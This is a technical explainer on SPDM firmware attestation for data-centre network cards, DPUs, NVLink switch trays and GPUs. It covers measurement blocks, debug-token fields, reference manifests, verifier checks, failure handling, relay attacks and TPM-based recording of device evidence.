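NVIDIA's *ConnectX-8 Measurements* defines nearly the same report for ConnectX-8, but NVIDIA does publish a reference value for that card's general hardware configuration, at index 12. It publishes none for either card's "instance-based" configuration, which presumably varies from card to card.

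Index 50 contains the data needed to request a debug token for the card. On ConnectX-8, this data includes a device-unique identifier from the chip. Because the identifier differs on every card, a shared reference file can't list it, but an owner can use it in an inventory. It also puts a hardware identifier into the signed record, as Cremers and colleagues wanted for SPDM in general, but it doesn't show which server the card is in.

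Under SPDM 1.1, 31 of a ConnectX-9's 51 blocks (indices 19 to 49) are filler containing only the byte 0xFF. NVIDIA drops them for SPDM 1.2 and later, so a verifier shouldn't treat their absence as tampering. This also suggests that these cards either support SPDM 1.2 already or soon will, even though NVIDIA's introduction mentions only version 1.1.

### Debug tokens and the four zero bytes

A debug token is a signed file that temporarily unlocks functions on one of these cards. Engineers sometimes need a token to diagnose a fault, because secure firmware blocks many diagnostic commands.

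According to NVIDIA's *Secure Firmware Update*, the host can read the card's control registers but needs a customer-support token to write to them. The token also unlocks commands for dumping the card's queues and for changing the state of a network connection. One of the unlocked commands appears from its name to read host memory. Direct writes to the card's flash stay disabled even with the token.

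To get a token, an administrator runs a tool on the host to create a request file for the card. A dedicated signing server signs the file, and the administrator loads the result onto the card. NVIDIA's *mlxtokengenerator* also covers tokens for debug firmware, for which the administrator must specify the firmware file. The tools can create and apply tokens for every suitable card on a host in one batch.

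The status field is 32 bits long and uses two bits for each of three token types: customer support, debug firmware and "FRC", which NVIDIA doesn't spell out. In each pair, the lower bit shows whether someone has applied the token since the last reset, and the upper bit shows whether it is in use now. The remaining 26 bits are reserved. Some possible readings are:

| Value | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0x00000000 | No token since the last reset |
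| 0x00000003 | A customer-support token is in use |
| 0x00000004 | Someone applied a debug-firmware token after the last reset, but it isn't in use now |
| 0x0000000F | Customer-support and debug-firmware tokens are both in use |

The expected value is all zeros because a token can make good firmware hashes misleading. Someone with a customer-support token could change the card's registers after boot without changing M-1 to M-4. Debug firmware should be easier to catch, since it would normally have a different hash. The "since last reset" bit matters because someone could apply a token, make a change and remove the token before the next check.

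A zero also has limits because the record goes back only to the last reset, whereas DMTF's standard debug report also includes a lifetime record. A reset clears changes in working memory but not necessarily changes in storage. In *Operational Security Requirements*, NVIDIA tells operators of its GB200 compute trays, which combine processors and GPUs, to remove the token after debugging and factory-reset the storage of the management controllers and the CPU. An inspector who sees only a zero can't tell whether an operator did this.

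ConnectX-7 won't report the field until firmware with version 1.2.0 of its report is released. Until then, matching hashes from a ConnectX-7 can't rule out debugging. Early ConnectX-8 firmware sets all 32 bits to 1 because the field had no meaning yet. A verifier could misread this as every token being active unless it checks the format version at index 1, which shows whether the field has meaning.

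### BlueField-3 has two parts that sign

A BlueField-3 contains a network card, Arm processors that run their own operating system, and its own BMC. NVIDIA's *DPU BMC SPDM Attestation via Redfish* lists two attestation targets. `Bluefield_DPU_IRoT`, the internal root of trust, covers the firmware of the network card and the Arm processors. `Bluefield_ERoT`, an external root of trust, covers the firmware of the DPU's BMC. An administrator has to query both because neither target's signature covers the other's firmware.

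The internal part reports 11 measurements, according to NVIDIA's *BlueField-3 Measurements*. Three are hashes of the security controller, NIC and Arm firmware. Two more contain the format version and the device identifier. NVIDIA publishes reference values for these five.

The other six are hashes of security settings and of rollback counters, which stop a device from returning to old firmware. These hashes vary between devices, and NVIDIA publishes no values for them. The hashed counters are also less useful than ConnectX-9's raw minimum versions, because a verifier can see that a counter has changed but not whether the device would still accept a vulnerable release. The BlueField-3 report has no debug-token field either.

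The Arm measurement covers firmware, and NVIDIA doesn't mention the operating system that starts afterwards. A DPU with correct measurements could therefore still run malicious software on its Arm processors, where the operating system can process network traffic.

BlueField's Redfish interface accepts only slot 0, so a customer who installs a certificate chain in another slot can't use that chain through Redfish. Each request for measurements also adds an entry to the event log, so the owner can see when it was made.

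### Several roots of trust on one switch tray

In a GB200 rack, GPUs exchange much of their data through NVLink switches instead of network cards. The switches sit on separate trays, each with its own processor and BMC. NVIDIA's *Switch System Attestation View* lists five external roots of trust on a tray: two for the switch chips and one each for the BMC, the FPGA and the processor's start-up firmware.

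Each protected component has two flash stores for its firmware. Its root of trust measures both, along with the two regions that hold the root of trust's own firmware, so a verifier can detect a bad image even in the store that isn't in use. The BMC collects the five reports, but each root of trust signs separately, and no signature covers the whole tray. A verifier therefore needs the expected number of reports to detect that the BMC has withheld one.

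The BMC is also one of the components being checked. Malicious BMC firmware can't simply give itself a clean report, because it can't forge its root of trust's signature, but it still controls which requests and answers get through.

A TPM on the tray's processor provides a sixth piece of evidence, which covers the operating system's boot loaders and some start-up settings. The BMC can't supply this evidence, so an administrator has to request it from the switch's operating system over a different network port. That operating system can also return the five SPDM reports, so the administrator can use them to check those from the BMC.

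Unlike the network cards, the external roots of trust don't accept customer certificates (NVIDIA, *eRoT (External Root of Trust)*, 2025). The newer NVLink 6 switch chip can itself attest. The list in NVIDIA's *NVLink6 ASIC Measurements* closely resembles the ConnectX-8 list, including the debug-token field, so one verifier could handle both with few changes.

### Cards from Broadcom, Intel and AMD

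Broadcom's recent cards support attestation too. Broadcom (2024) lists hardware secure boot and SPDM 1.2 for the BCM57608, a 400-gigabit-per-second controller. On paper that is ahead of NVIDIA, because the version 1.2 signature also covers the negotiation. Broadcom's *BCM57708 Ethernet NIC Adapters* describes an 800-gigabit card for large AI clusters with attestation, a root of trust in the chip and "peer memory direct", which presumably gives the card direct access to GPU memory. Broadcom (2026) lists SPDM and MCTP for Thor Ultra, its 800-gigabit NIC for PCIe 6.

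Intel specifies "signed SPDM" version 1.1.2 for its E835 cards, using MCTP over SMBus or PCIe. This should suit a server whose BMC already collects evidence from NVIDIA cards.

These product briefs show that a card can attest, but a verifier also needs to know what each measurement block means and which values to expect. Before buying, a customer should ask Broadcom or Intel for the measurement list, a sample report and the reference values for a current firmware release.

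Public documents contain less information about AMD's Pensando cards, so a buyer should ask specifically whether the card supplies both signed measurements and the certificates needed to check them. A different kind of AMD product, the Alveo MA35D video processing card, shows why. According to *SPDM Attestation*, from Xilinx, the chip maker AMD bought in 2022, the card supports `GET_MEASUREMENTS`, but its command list has no request for certificates. A remote verifier would have to get the card's public key some other way before it could check a signature.

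### Older cards

The earliest card on NVIDIA's attestation list is ConnectX-7. Earlier cards, back to ConnectX-4, can have secure firmware updates. Before activating a new image, a card with this feature checks NVIDIA's signature, confirms that the image is for the right model and supports secure updates too, and rejects any release on a list of forbidden versions. It also stops the host from writing to the flash directly.

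Intel's older E810 has similar protection. Intel says that a hardware root of trust authenticates access to the firmware and critical settings, that updates are signed, and that the card recovers automatically from corruption.

These features make it much harder to install malicious firmware, but they don't produce a signed report. On a ConnectX-4, NVIDIA's `flint` tool prints the firmware version and a line such as "Security Attributes: secure-fw, dev". This output is unsigned, like the version string from `nvidia-smi`.

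## How does a verifier decide that a measurement is good?

A verifier first checks that a report is genuine and recent, then compares each measurement with the value the maker published for that firmware. If all the measurements match, the device has loaded one of the maker's published releases. The customer still has to decide whether that release is acceptable, because old releases with known flaws also match.

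### The checks in order

The Open Compute Project's *Attestation of System Components v1.1* (2023) lists five jobs for the platform that does the checking. It finds the devices, collects their measurements, verifies the certificates, verifies the signature, and then accepts each device or decides what to do about it. (The project is an industry group, founded by Facebook, Intel and Rackspace, that publishes designs for data-centre hardware.) NVIDIA's GPU verifier splits the work into smaller steps and reports most of the results separately. The main ones are:

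| Check | What the verifier compares | What a failure can mean |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Each certificate's signature, up to a root the verifier already holds | A counterfeit device or a damaged chain |
| Revocation | Each certificate's status on the maker's server | The maker has withdrawn a key |
| Nonce | The number in the signed messages and the number the verifier sent | An old answer |
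| Signature | The messages and the device's public key | Someone altered the answer, or it is corrupt |
| Firmware identity | The firmware hash in the certificate and the one in the report | The key belongs to different firmware |
| Reference file | The file's own signature, certificates and revocation status | Forged or withdrawn reference values |
| Measurements | Each value and the reference value at the same index | Different firmware or settings |

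The order of the checks matters little as long as the verifier accepts nothing until every check has passed. In a log from the NVIDIA forum thread *CPU attestation failure in AMD SEV SNP CVM + H100*, the verifier checks the certificates and their revocation status first, then the nonce, and later the signature. Comparing the nonce early is useful because it is quick and a mismatch lets the verifier skip the remaining checks, though a match proves nothing until the signature is verified.

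The verifier uses OCSP (Online Certificate Status Protocol) to check whether a certificate has been revoked. It sends the certificate's details to NVIDIA's server and gets back "good", "revoked" or "unknown". An attacker could replay an old "good", so the verifier includes a nonce in the request, separate from the one it sends the device. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* uses the options `-noverify` and `-no_nonce`, which turn off the checks on the reply's signature and freshness. That is fine for testing the connection, but a verifier that copied the command would accept a forged reply.

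The firmware identity check detects altered firmware that reports the original release's hash. Under DICE, the certificate for the firmware's key contains the hash of the code that loaded, which won't match the reported hash.

On a ConnectX-7, the verifier can't directly compare the hashes in the certificates with those in the measurement blocks, because the former are SHA-384 and the latter are SHA-512, so they never match even on a genuine card. The verifier needs the separate reference file for the certificate hashes. NVIDIA supplies this file on request, and a customer worried about altered firmware should ask for it.

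### A ConnectX-7 reference file, value by value

A Reference Integrity Manifest (RIM) is a signed file of reference values for one release. NVIDIA's RIMs for GPUs use an older format called SWID, while those for its network cards use CoRIM, a compact binary format that the IETF is still drafting. According to NVIDIA's *Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM)*, the CoRIM files follow draft 6 and are available for ConnectX-7, ConnectX-8, ConnectX-9 and BlueField-3.

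A wiki page from the IETF's working group on remote attestation goes through one of these files, for ConnectX-7 firmware 28.39.4082. In April 2025, a member fetched it from NVIDIA's RIM service with an ordinary web request:

```
GET /v1/rim/NV_NIC_FIRMWARE_CX7_28.39.4082-LTS_MCX713104AC-ADA
```

The service returned a short JSON document with the manifest in base64. After decoding it and removing two outer tags that newer drafts have dropped, the member opened it with `cocli`, a tool for reading CoRIM files. It contains five reference values. The table gives the first six bytes of each hash, converted to hexadecimal:

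| Index | Form | Reference value | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raw, 4 bytes | `00 00 00 01` | Version of the report format |
| 2 | SHA-512 | `f8 f6 ea 6f a0 3b` … | First changeable code |
| 3 | SHA-512 | `05 98 af 8e 38 b1` … | Secondary boot code |
| 4 | SHA-512 | `52 cf 17 2e b0 2d` … | Runtime code |
| 5 | SHA-512 | `6a c2 ed c7 75 2c` … | Manifest of hashes |

The last byte at index 1 is the major version, so the format is 1.0.0. The verifier checks that each of the other four matches, byte for byte, the 64-byte hash at the same index in the card's signed answer.

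Suppose a card returns the hashes expected for a release's boot code (indices 2 and 3) but different ones for the runtime code (indices 4 and 5). Someone may have installed another release with the same boot code, so the verifier should look for the two unexpected hashes in NVIDIA's other manifests before it treats the card as compromised.

NVIDIA's pages give two different meanings for index 1. In the description of the manifest, and in the manifest file itself, index 1 is the format version. In the list of ConnectX-7 measurements, it is the hash of the fuses and straps, and the format version appears only in later firmware, at index 6. Both sources number the four firmware hashes from 2 to 5. If a card follows the list, a verifier that compares the card's index 1 directly with the manifest's will compare a 64-byte hash with a 4-byte number and reject a genuine card.

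The type and length of the block show what it contains. A four-byte block of type 0x83 holds the version, and a 64-byte block of type 0x01 holds the hash of the fuses and straps. The manifest has no value for that hash.

The verifier also has to know which manifest to fetch, but an answer in this format doesn't include the firmware's version number. The host can supply it without weakening the check, because if the host gives the wrong version, the verifier fetches the wrong manifest and the hashes don't match.

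The manifest's internal name starts with `15b3102115b3003300`, nine bytes of PCI codes for the card's maker and model. Later ConnectX-7 firmware reports a nine-byte identifier made of the same codes, so the verifier can check that the manifest is for the right model. One problem noted on the IETF page is that the reference values themselves are labelled only "NVIDIA", with no product. Software that handles many makers' files would have to work out the product from the file's name.

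### Who signed the manifest?

The manifest needs its own signature check, since anyone who could replace it could make bad firmware match. It contains the address and hash of the signer's certificate, but these don't prove anything by themselves, because a forger could put in those of a different certificate. According to NVIDIA's *COSE Validation*, the signer's certificate leads through an intermediate certificate to a root that NVIDIA uses only for CoRIM files. The verifier should get that root separately, in advance.

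The certificate in the example is valid from January 2025 to the end of 2039, so a manifest for a flawed release won't expire soon. The certificate's name refers to ConnectX-7 as a whole, not to one release. If NVIDIA revoked the certificate to withdraw one bad release, it would presumably withdraw every other manifest with the same signer too.

### NVIDIA's services and the choice of verifier

NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* describes three online services. The RIM service supplies reference values, and the revocation service answers OCSP requests. The NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service (NRAS) takes a device's evidence, does all the checks and returns a signed verdict, called a token.

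A third party can check NVIDIA's signature on the token without trusting the operator who passes it on. The token includes the nonce, so a third party that wants a fresh result should choose the nonce itself. NRAS runs in a protected environment that can attest its own software, and one of its error codes suggests that this is Amazon's Nitro. NVIDIA collects the IP address and unique identity of each GPU that uses the service, so it can learn a lot about who operates which GPUs.

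The customer can also run NVIDIA's verifier on its own computer. NVIDIA's *Integration Options* recommends this for isolated networks and says it needs no network after setup. But the workflow in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* still uses the RIM and revocation services, so a customer with an isolated network would need local copies of the RIMs and revocation data. NVIDIA's Trust Outpost, described in *Customer-Managed Attestation*, provides these copies but requires an agreement with NVIDIA.

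| Option | Who does the comparison | What still comes from NVIDIA |
|---|---|---|
| NRAS | NVIDIA | Everything, including the verdict |
| Local verifier | The customer, with NVIDIA's software | Reference files and revocation status |
| Trust Outpost | The customer, with NVIDIA's software | The same data, cached on site |
| The customer's own verifier | The customer | Reference files, root certificates and revocation status |

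NVIDIA rates NRAS highest for security, which is reasonable for a customer who trusts NVIDIA and doubts the host. Such a customer shouldn't run a local verifier on the GPU server. An inspector who doesn't want NVIDIA to make the decision should run a verifier on a separate computer.

Customers may have to write their own verifier for network cards, because NVIDIA describes NRAS as a service for GPUs and platforms and mentions other kinds of device as a future possibility. NVIDIA does publicly offer root certificates for ConnectX-7 and BlueField-3 for download.

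The services may become harder to access. API keys are optional for now, but NVIDIA's *Deployment Guide* says all production deployments will need one in future. A customer that depends on the services should save the manifests for its firmware while it can.

### What always rests on NVIDIA's word

A customer with a saved root certificate can check the certificate chain, the nonce and the signature without contacting NVIDIA. The customer can also compare each device's current measurements with those it reported on arrival, which the Open Compute Project accepts as one way to establish trust. A large operator can also compare devices with each other. Cards of the same model with the same firmware should have the same firmware hashes, so a single altered card would stand out.

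None of this shows what the firmware does. Its source code is closed, so a customer can't build it and compute the expected hash. In *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, a user asked how to reproduce a GPU's measurements. The reply explained what the measurements cover but gave no method. The GPU manifests don't help much either, because they label their entries with little more than a number.

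*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) lists the lack of public specifications as a main obstacle to analysing these GPUs. Census Labs tested H100 attestation on Google Cloud and found that the core steps worked as expected. Such a test can show that the checks run properly, but not that the hashed firmware is sound.

A matching hash therefore shows that the device measured a release that NVIDIA published. If NVIDIA signed a release that contained a backdoor, by mistake or under pressure from a government, every check would still pass.

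### What the device has to measure

A verifier can check only what the device reports, so the Open Compute Project also sets requirements for devices. A device must measure everything that affects its security, including code, settings and debug features. It must take fresh measurements and support SPDM 1.2 or later. The manufacturer must supply a statement explaining how the device meets the requirements, and a buyer can ask for it.

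NVIDIA says that attestation on its network products follows the project's guidelines, but gives the protocol version as SPDM 1.1. As documented, the products don't meet the 2023 requirements, because they use that version and lack the flag for fresh measurements.

### Genuine devices that fail

Most published reports of failed GPU checks come from confidential computing (CC), where NVIDIA first introduced the checks. The verifier makes the same kind of comparison for a Blackwell GPU with CC off, so the same kinds of fault could occur there.

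The clearest case is a memory repair. Some Hopper GPUs develop faults in a channel of their HBM3, the fast memory next to the processor. NVIDIA's diagnostics can permanently switch off the bad channel by burning fuses, so the GPU doesn't have to be returned. But the repair changes the GPU's measurements. According to NVIDIA's advisory, drivers before 550.127.05 don't treat the change as legitimate, and attestation fails with a measurement mismatch. The advisory lists five affected drivers, from 550.54.14 to 550.113.

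A newer driver fixes the fault, although the old driver didn't cause it. This is probably because each driver release has its own manifest, and the later manifests allow for repaired memory.

To prevent such failures, the Open Compute Project requires manufacturers to leave out anything that makes measurements "brittle", such as settings that change often and don't affect security. This rule is hard to apply to fuses, because some can affect security, such as one that enables a debug interface, while others may only record a repair.

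Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists another known issue, in which GPU attestation may fail with a mismatch at index 9. Fully stopping and starting the virtual machine fixes this, but rebooting from inside it doesn't. Altered firmware in flash is unlikely to be the cause, since it would survive a full stop and start. Google and NVIDIA are working on a fix.

A genuine device can also fail verification because the reference value is missing. A user in the forum thread *H200 Confidential Compute Fully Supported?* pointed to a report that the RIM service had no file for one version of the H200's flash firmware, though it had one for what looked like a newer version.

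### Should a failed check stop a job?

NVIDIA's *Attestation Troubleshooting Guide* tells owners to take a system out of service and replace it if a GPU in production mode keeps failing because of mismatches, even with a supported driver and flash firmware. An operator who followed this advice without seeing the memory advisory could have discarded a healthy GPU.

Automatic rules multiply the problem. Suppose a training job needs 8,000 GPUs, and one genuine GPU in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason. If the failures are independent, the chance that every GPU passes is

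$$0.999^{8000} \approx 0.0003,$$

or about 0.03%. A rule that blocks the job on any failure would block nearly every job, and the operator would soon turn it off. Real failures also tend to come together, because one faulty driver release can affect every repaired GPU in the cluster.

The Open Compute Project leaves the response to the operator, who can admit the device with a notice, repair it, isolate it or disable it. A sensible policy depends on which check failed:

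| Result | Likely causes | First response |
|---|---|---|
| No reply from a server, or no reference file | Network fault or unlisted firmware | Retry, then use a recent saved copy |
| Mismatch with a valid signature | Known fault, other firmware, debug mode or tampering | Give the device no new jobs, restart it fully, look for an advisory |
| Bad signature or nonce | Corrupt data, a software bug or a forged answer | Repeat once with a new nonce, then isolate the device |
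| Revoked device certificate | NVIDIA has withdrawn the key | Isolate and replace the device |

If a training job is already running, the operator can usually wait for the next checkpoint (a saved copy of the model's state) before replacing the server. If the signature remains bad, stopping sooner is justified.

If the verifier accepts a device whenever the revocation server doesn't answer, an attacker on the network can block the server to hide a revocation. Saved copies therefore need an expiry date. An exception for a known fault should name the GPU model, the measurement index and, if possible, the exact alternative value, because an operator who permanently ignores index 9 would also miss any tampering that shows up there.

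Software that applies these rules to NRAS has to check individual error codes. Code 5009 means the service has no reference file, which is often harmless, while 5002 means a certificate has been revoked. Treating every code above 5000 as a server problem would let a revoked device through.

### Why old releases still match

A manifest lists the measurements expected from a release, whether or not the release is secure. In April 2025, the RIM service still listed driver 535.104.05, although NVIDIA had moved on to the 550 series. A GPU with the older driver's firmware could therefore still match that driver's manifest.

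NVIDIA can withdraw a GPU release by revoking the certificate behind its manifest. According to its troubleshooting guide, users should treat a revoked driver or flash firmware version as unusable. The verifier reports a warning for a milder status, `CERT_HOLD`. In the certificate standard, a hold is a revocation that the issuer can later lift. NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* lists the status of each manifest alongside the supported combinations of GPU, driver and firmware.

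A customer who relies on revocation alone is exposed from the day NVIDIA fixes a flaw until the day it revokes the old release, if it ever does. The policy should therefore set its own minimum version, $v_{\min}$, and accept a device only if all the checks pass and its version $v$ is at least $v_{\min}$.

The source of $v$ depends on the device. A ConnectX-9 reports security version numbers in its signed measurements. For a ConnectX-7, the verifier can use the version in the matching manifest. For a GPU, NRAS includes the driver and flash firmware versions in its results. The IETF's CoRIM draft has separate rules for comparing security version numbers, but the ConnectX-7 file contains only exact values, so the customer has to write the rule.

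The verifier has to compare each part of the driver version as a number. In text order, 550.127.05 comes before 550.54.14, so a rule that used text order would reject the driver that fixes the memory problem and accept one that has it.

If an operator raises the minimum before installing the update, every device fails verification at once. Rolling back an update may not be possible. For example, NVIDIA doesn't support going from Hopper firmware 1.8.0 or later back to 1.7.1 or earlier on its HGX boards. An operator should therefore test a new release on a few servers, update the rest, and only then raise the minimum.

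Even when the version is current, the "driver" measurements don't cover the driver itself. The forum user who asked about them had loaded a modified NVIDIA kernel module, and verification still passed. A customer who wants to know whether the driver is genuine has to check the host separately.

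## Can the evidence be relayed, faked or out of date?

A report can pass every check and still come from a card outside the server the verifier asked about, because the nonce shows only that a genuine device signed the report recently.

### Two servers and one nonce

Suppose server A contains a GPU with altered firmware, and server B, in another building, contains the same model with NVIDIA's current firmware. A remote verifier sends a nonce to server A. The operator's software on A forwards the nonce to B, B's GPU signs the nonce and its own measurements, and A returns the answer as its own. The certificates lead to NVIDIA's root, the nonce is right and the hashes match the reference values, but nothing in the signed data identifies the server.

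Relaying evidence from server B doesn't work if the host on server A is honest and does the checking itself. The host writes its request to the mailbox of the GPU in a particular slot, so that GPU has to answer. That GPU doesn't have the key of the GPU in server B, and it normally can't reach server B without the host's help. Slides from the Linux Plumbers Conference (2022) describe this kind of checking by the host for servers without confidential virtual machines, where the operating system attests the devices and Linux may be the root of trust.

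A counterfeit network card could relay evidence by sending the nonce out of its own port to an accomplice who has a genuine card, then returning the genuine card's answer. If the genuine card is the one the customer ordered, stolen during delivery, the serial number will also be right. An administrator can prevent this by checking a new card before anyone connects its network cable.

Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, relayed a GPU's evidence to deceive software that relies on confidential computing. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor and used it to forge evidence of a confidential virtual machine. They then presented an NVIDIA report from a different computer as their own, and ran two applications without any protection while attestation still succeeded. They needed the stolen key only to forge the processor's evidence, which doesn't exist when confidential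 computing is off. In that case, an operator needs only a second GPU and a network connection to relay a report.

Even with confidential computing on, a verifier has to establish that the processor and the GPU belong together. Intel collects their evidence separately, and its documentation allows for a GPU in a remote server. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026), a draft by engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA, defines an optional field for whether all the components are provably bound to each other. The field's value can be "unknown".

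### Lists of keys and serial numbers

The simplest defence is for the owner or inspector to record each card's long-lived public key at installation and afterwards accept only that key for that slot. An answer from an unrelated card then fails. If two slots return the same key, at least one of the answers is a relay, so an operator can't use one good GPU to answer for a hundred bad ones.

A platform certificate is a more formal version of the list. The server's maker signs a statement of the components it installed, which can include their serial numbers. The verifier compares these with the serial numbers in the devices' own certificates, though not every device certificate has a serial number for the device. *An EAT Profile for Trustworthy Device Assignment* (Poirier and Fossati, 2026) proposes a format for sending SPDM evidence to a remote verifier, with each device named from its certificate,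 as in `ACME:WIDGET:0123456789`. The draft's security section is still a "TODO" placeholder. For NVIDIA GPUs, the verdict includes an identifier, which differs between GPUs in Intel's sample output.

A platform certificate describes the server as it left the factory, so it goes out of date whenever a repair replaces a card. It also can't show where a card is now. An operator can move a GPU listed in server A's certificate to server B and let it answer SPDM requests from there.

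### Do two routes or an encrypted link help?

If an attacker controls only the operating system, comparing the BMC's answer with the host's reveals the relay, because the two keys differ. An owner who controls both the host and the BMC can defeat this check by sending both requests to the same card in server B, so that the keys match.

Link encryption helps an honest host detect a counterfeit network card. The host opens an SPDM session with the card and sends it the keys for encrypting the PCIe link. If a counterfeit card forwards the session to a genuine card elsewhere, only the genuine card gets the keys. The counterfeit can't decrypt the next PCIe packet, so the link fails. Both the host and the card must support link encryption, and NVIDIA's network devices don't appear to.

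A remote verifier gains little from link encryption, because a dishonest host has the link keys and the verifier can't observe the link. Opening an SPDM session directly from the verifier to the GPU doesn't help either, since the operator can forward the whole session to server B. A similar problem affects attestation over TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The IETF draft *Intra-handshake Attestation* (2026) finds that one proposed way of tying evidence to a connection doesn't prevent relay because it doesn't include a shared secret.

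An SPDM session can prevent relay only if the workload travels through it. CC mode does this, since the driver and the GPU derive the keys for their traffic from the session. If another GPU holds those keys, the local GPU can't read the work. With CC off, the host sends the work outside any session and can choose any GPU to receive it.

### Proving where a machine is

Flashbots, which builds software for the Ethereum blockchain, points out that attestation shows what code is running but not where. After Chuang and colleagues reported their attack, several blockchain projects began checking where their servers were or listing the individual processors they would accept.

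*Proof of Cloud* (2025) ties a confidential virtual machine's evidence to a physical TPM that the cloud provider has certified. *PRA-TLS* (2026) uses a key that protected programs can derive only if they run on the same machine. One program encrypts the verifier's nonce and another has to decrypt it, so a request sent to a different machine fails. Both methods need the main processor's confidential computing features, and *Proof of Cloud* also depends on the provider's honesty. They could help a cloud customer but not someone inspecting the cloud provider.

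A relay adds delay, but the delay can be too small for the verifier to detect. Suppose a card's signing time varies by 5 milliseconds. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond, so relaying to a card 500 km away adds only 5 milliseconds to the round trip, which the verifier can't distinguish from normal variation. A card in the next rack adds far too little delay to detect. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) instead uses timing to identify an individual GPU by its memory delays. It also uses network evidence to reject false claims about location, which is easier than confirming true ones.

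An inspector who can enter the building can do better by connecting a trusted computer to the card's management bus, asking for the measurements directly, and then sealing the server. The check then doesn't depend on an honest host until someone breaks the seal.

### Recording device evidence in the TPM

A server's start-up firmware can query the cards before an operating system runs. On modern servers, this firmware follows UEFI, the standard that replaced the BIOS. As it lists the PCIe devices, it can check each one for a mailbox that accepts SPDM, read the device's certificates, send a challenge and collect the measurements. It then adds the results to the running hashes in the TPM's platform configuration registers (PCRs), a step called extending, and writes the data to an event log.

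The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform Firmware Profile Specification* (2023) specifies which data go into which register. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* puts the firmware of SPDM devices in PCR 2, with the event type `EV_EFI_SPDM_FIRMWARE_BLOB`. The TCG profile puts device settings in PCR 3. A ConnectX-7 labels the hash of its fuses and straps as firmware, so that hash would presumably go into PCR 2.

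EDK II (2024), the TianoCore community's open-source code on which many makers base their UEFI firmware, includes a library that authenticates SPDM devices and records the results. Its log entries have a section describing the PCIe device, but the version for USB devices is still unwritten. The library works only if the server maker includes it in its own firmware, so a buyer should ask for a sample event log to check.

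### A test in an emulator

De Freitas, Simplicio and colleagues built a complete computer in software as a proof of concept and published it in May 2026 (*A UEFI System with SPDM to Protect Against Unauthorized Device Connections*). Its emulated PCIe solid-state drive, network card and GPU could all answer SPDM requests, as could its USB flash drive, mouse and keyboard.

The emulator first hashed the UEFI firmware and compared the result with a signed value. The firmware then authenticated an emulated TPM and checked each PCIe and USB device in turn. It extended the certificates, challenges and measurements into the TPM, and did not initialise any device that failed its check. The devices also authenticated the firmware, so a card wouldn't have to trust an unknown host.

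De Freitas and colleagues tried four scenarios. With everything in order, the computer started normally. It stopped at once when they changed the firmware without updating the expected hash, or signed the hash with an unrecognised key. In the last scenario, they altered the certificate that the firmware expected from devices. Every device failed, including the boot drive, so the operating system never started.

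In a comparison of 10,000 starts with SPDM and 10,000 without, SPDM raised the average number of processor instructions from 10.2 to 11.5 billion (13%) and the average number of cycles from 12.4 to 13.4 billion (8%). This added between 0.3 and 0.6 seconds on the test processor. Real cards would probably take longer, because their small processors have to compute the signatures.

The design seems sound, but the tests cover only part of it. All the devices shared one certificate, and no scenario included a device with a valid certificate but the wrong firmware hash, which is the most important case for firmware attestation. The protection also ends when the firmware hands control to Linux, which can initialise a device that the firmware refused. The H100 and ConnectX-7 both support SPDM, so someone could test the system with real cards, though perhaps without the step in which the card authenticates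 the firmware. De Freitas and colleagues plan to build custom hardware because they mistakenly believe no SPDM devices are on sale.

### What a TPM quote proves

A remote verifier reads the TPM's record by requesting a quote, in which the TPM signs chosen PCR values and the verifier's nonce. As *Peacock* (2026) explains, the maker certifies an endorsement key in each TPM, but the TPM can't sign quotes with it. The TPM creates a separate attestation key for that, and the verifier has to check that this key belongs to the right TPM.

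The verifier can use the quote and the event log to repeat the hashing and confirm that the log is complete. Malware that arrives after start-up can add entries, but it can't remove the earlier ones without a restart.

The verifier still has to trust the UEFI firmware to query the real cards and record their actual responses. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II* calls the platform firmware the root of trust for measurement for this reason. An owner who installs altered UEFI firmware could have it record the hashes of a good card. The UEFI firmware's own hash goes into PCR 0, where the verifier can compare it with the server maker's value. But this helps only if something other than that firmware computes the hash, such as a hardware check in the main processor.

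The standard log entry contains the card's measurement but not its signature, so a remote verifier can't check the signature afterwards. The signature also covers the UEFI firmware's nonce, not the verifier's. In these respects, a quote is weaker evidence about a card than a report the verifier requests directly.

A TPM quote ties the card's measurements to one server's start-up. To relay a convincing answer, the operator needs a whole clean server instead of one good GPU. That is a real obstacle if the operator has altered every server, but not if a single clean one is enough. *Proof of Cloud* treats forwarding TPM requests to another machine as its main threat, so a verifier should record each TPM's endorsement key as well as each card's key.

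The record also omits some of a GPU's firmware, because UEFI firmware finishes before the driver loads the GSP's main firmware from disk. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture can partly fill this gap by hashing firmware files as drivers load them and extending the hashes into PCR 10. Relying on that evidence also requires trusting the Linux kernel.

On some servers the BMC has its own TPM. TianoCore's *Looking Forward* lists a separate set of PCRs for it, including one for the devices that the BMC loads. A quote from the host's TPM doesn't cover these PCRs, so the verifier needs a second quote from the BMC's TPM.

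### Old measurements with new signatures

Even a report from the right card may be out of date, because a new signature can cover an old measurement. If an attacker exploits the running firmware on the second day of a 60-day training run and nobody resets the card, the hashes stay the same in every later daily report.

| Event | What happens to the firmware hashes |
|---|---|
| Someone exploits running firmware | Unchanged |
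| The host changes the GPU's registers or memory | Unchanged |
| The card resets with the same firmware | Unchanged |
| The card resets with different firmware | Changed |
| A live update replaces running firmware | Changed only if the card measures again |
| An update waits in flash for a reset | Normally unchanged until the reset |

With CC off, a dishonest host can see much more of the GPU in ordinary operation, without needing an exploit. Gu and colleagues read the H100's 16 MB main register window four bytes at a time, in about 4.2 million reads. About 333,000 of the reads (7.94%) returned a value other than zero or an error with CC off, compared with only 1,042 with CC on. NVIDIA doesn't document most of these registers, so the counts don't show how many are dangerous.

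The simplest remedy is to reset the card, which clears an attack that exists only in working memory and makes the card measure its firmware again as it loads. An honest host can reset the card, attest it and start the job immediately. The attacker then has to repeat the exploit, which remains possible until the owner fixes the flaw.

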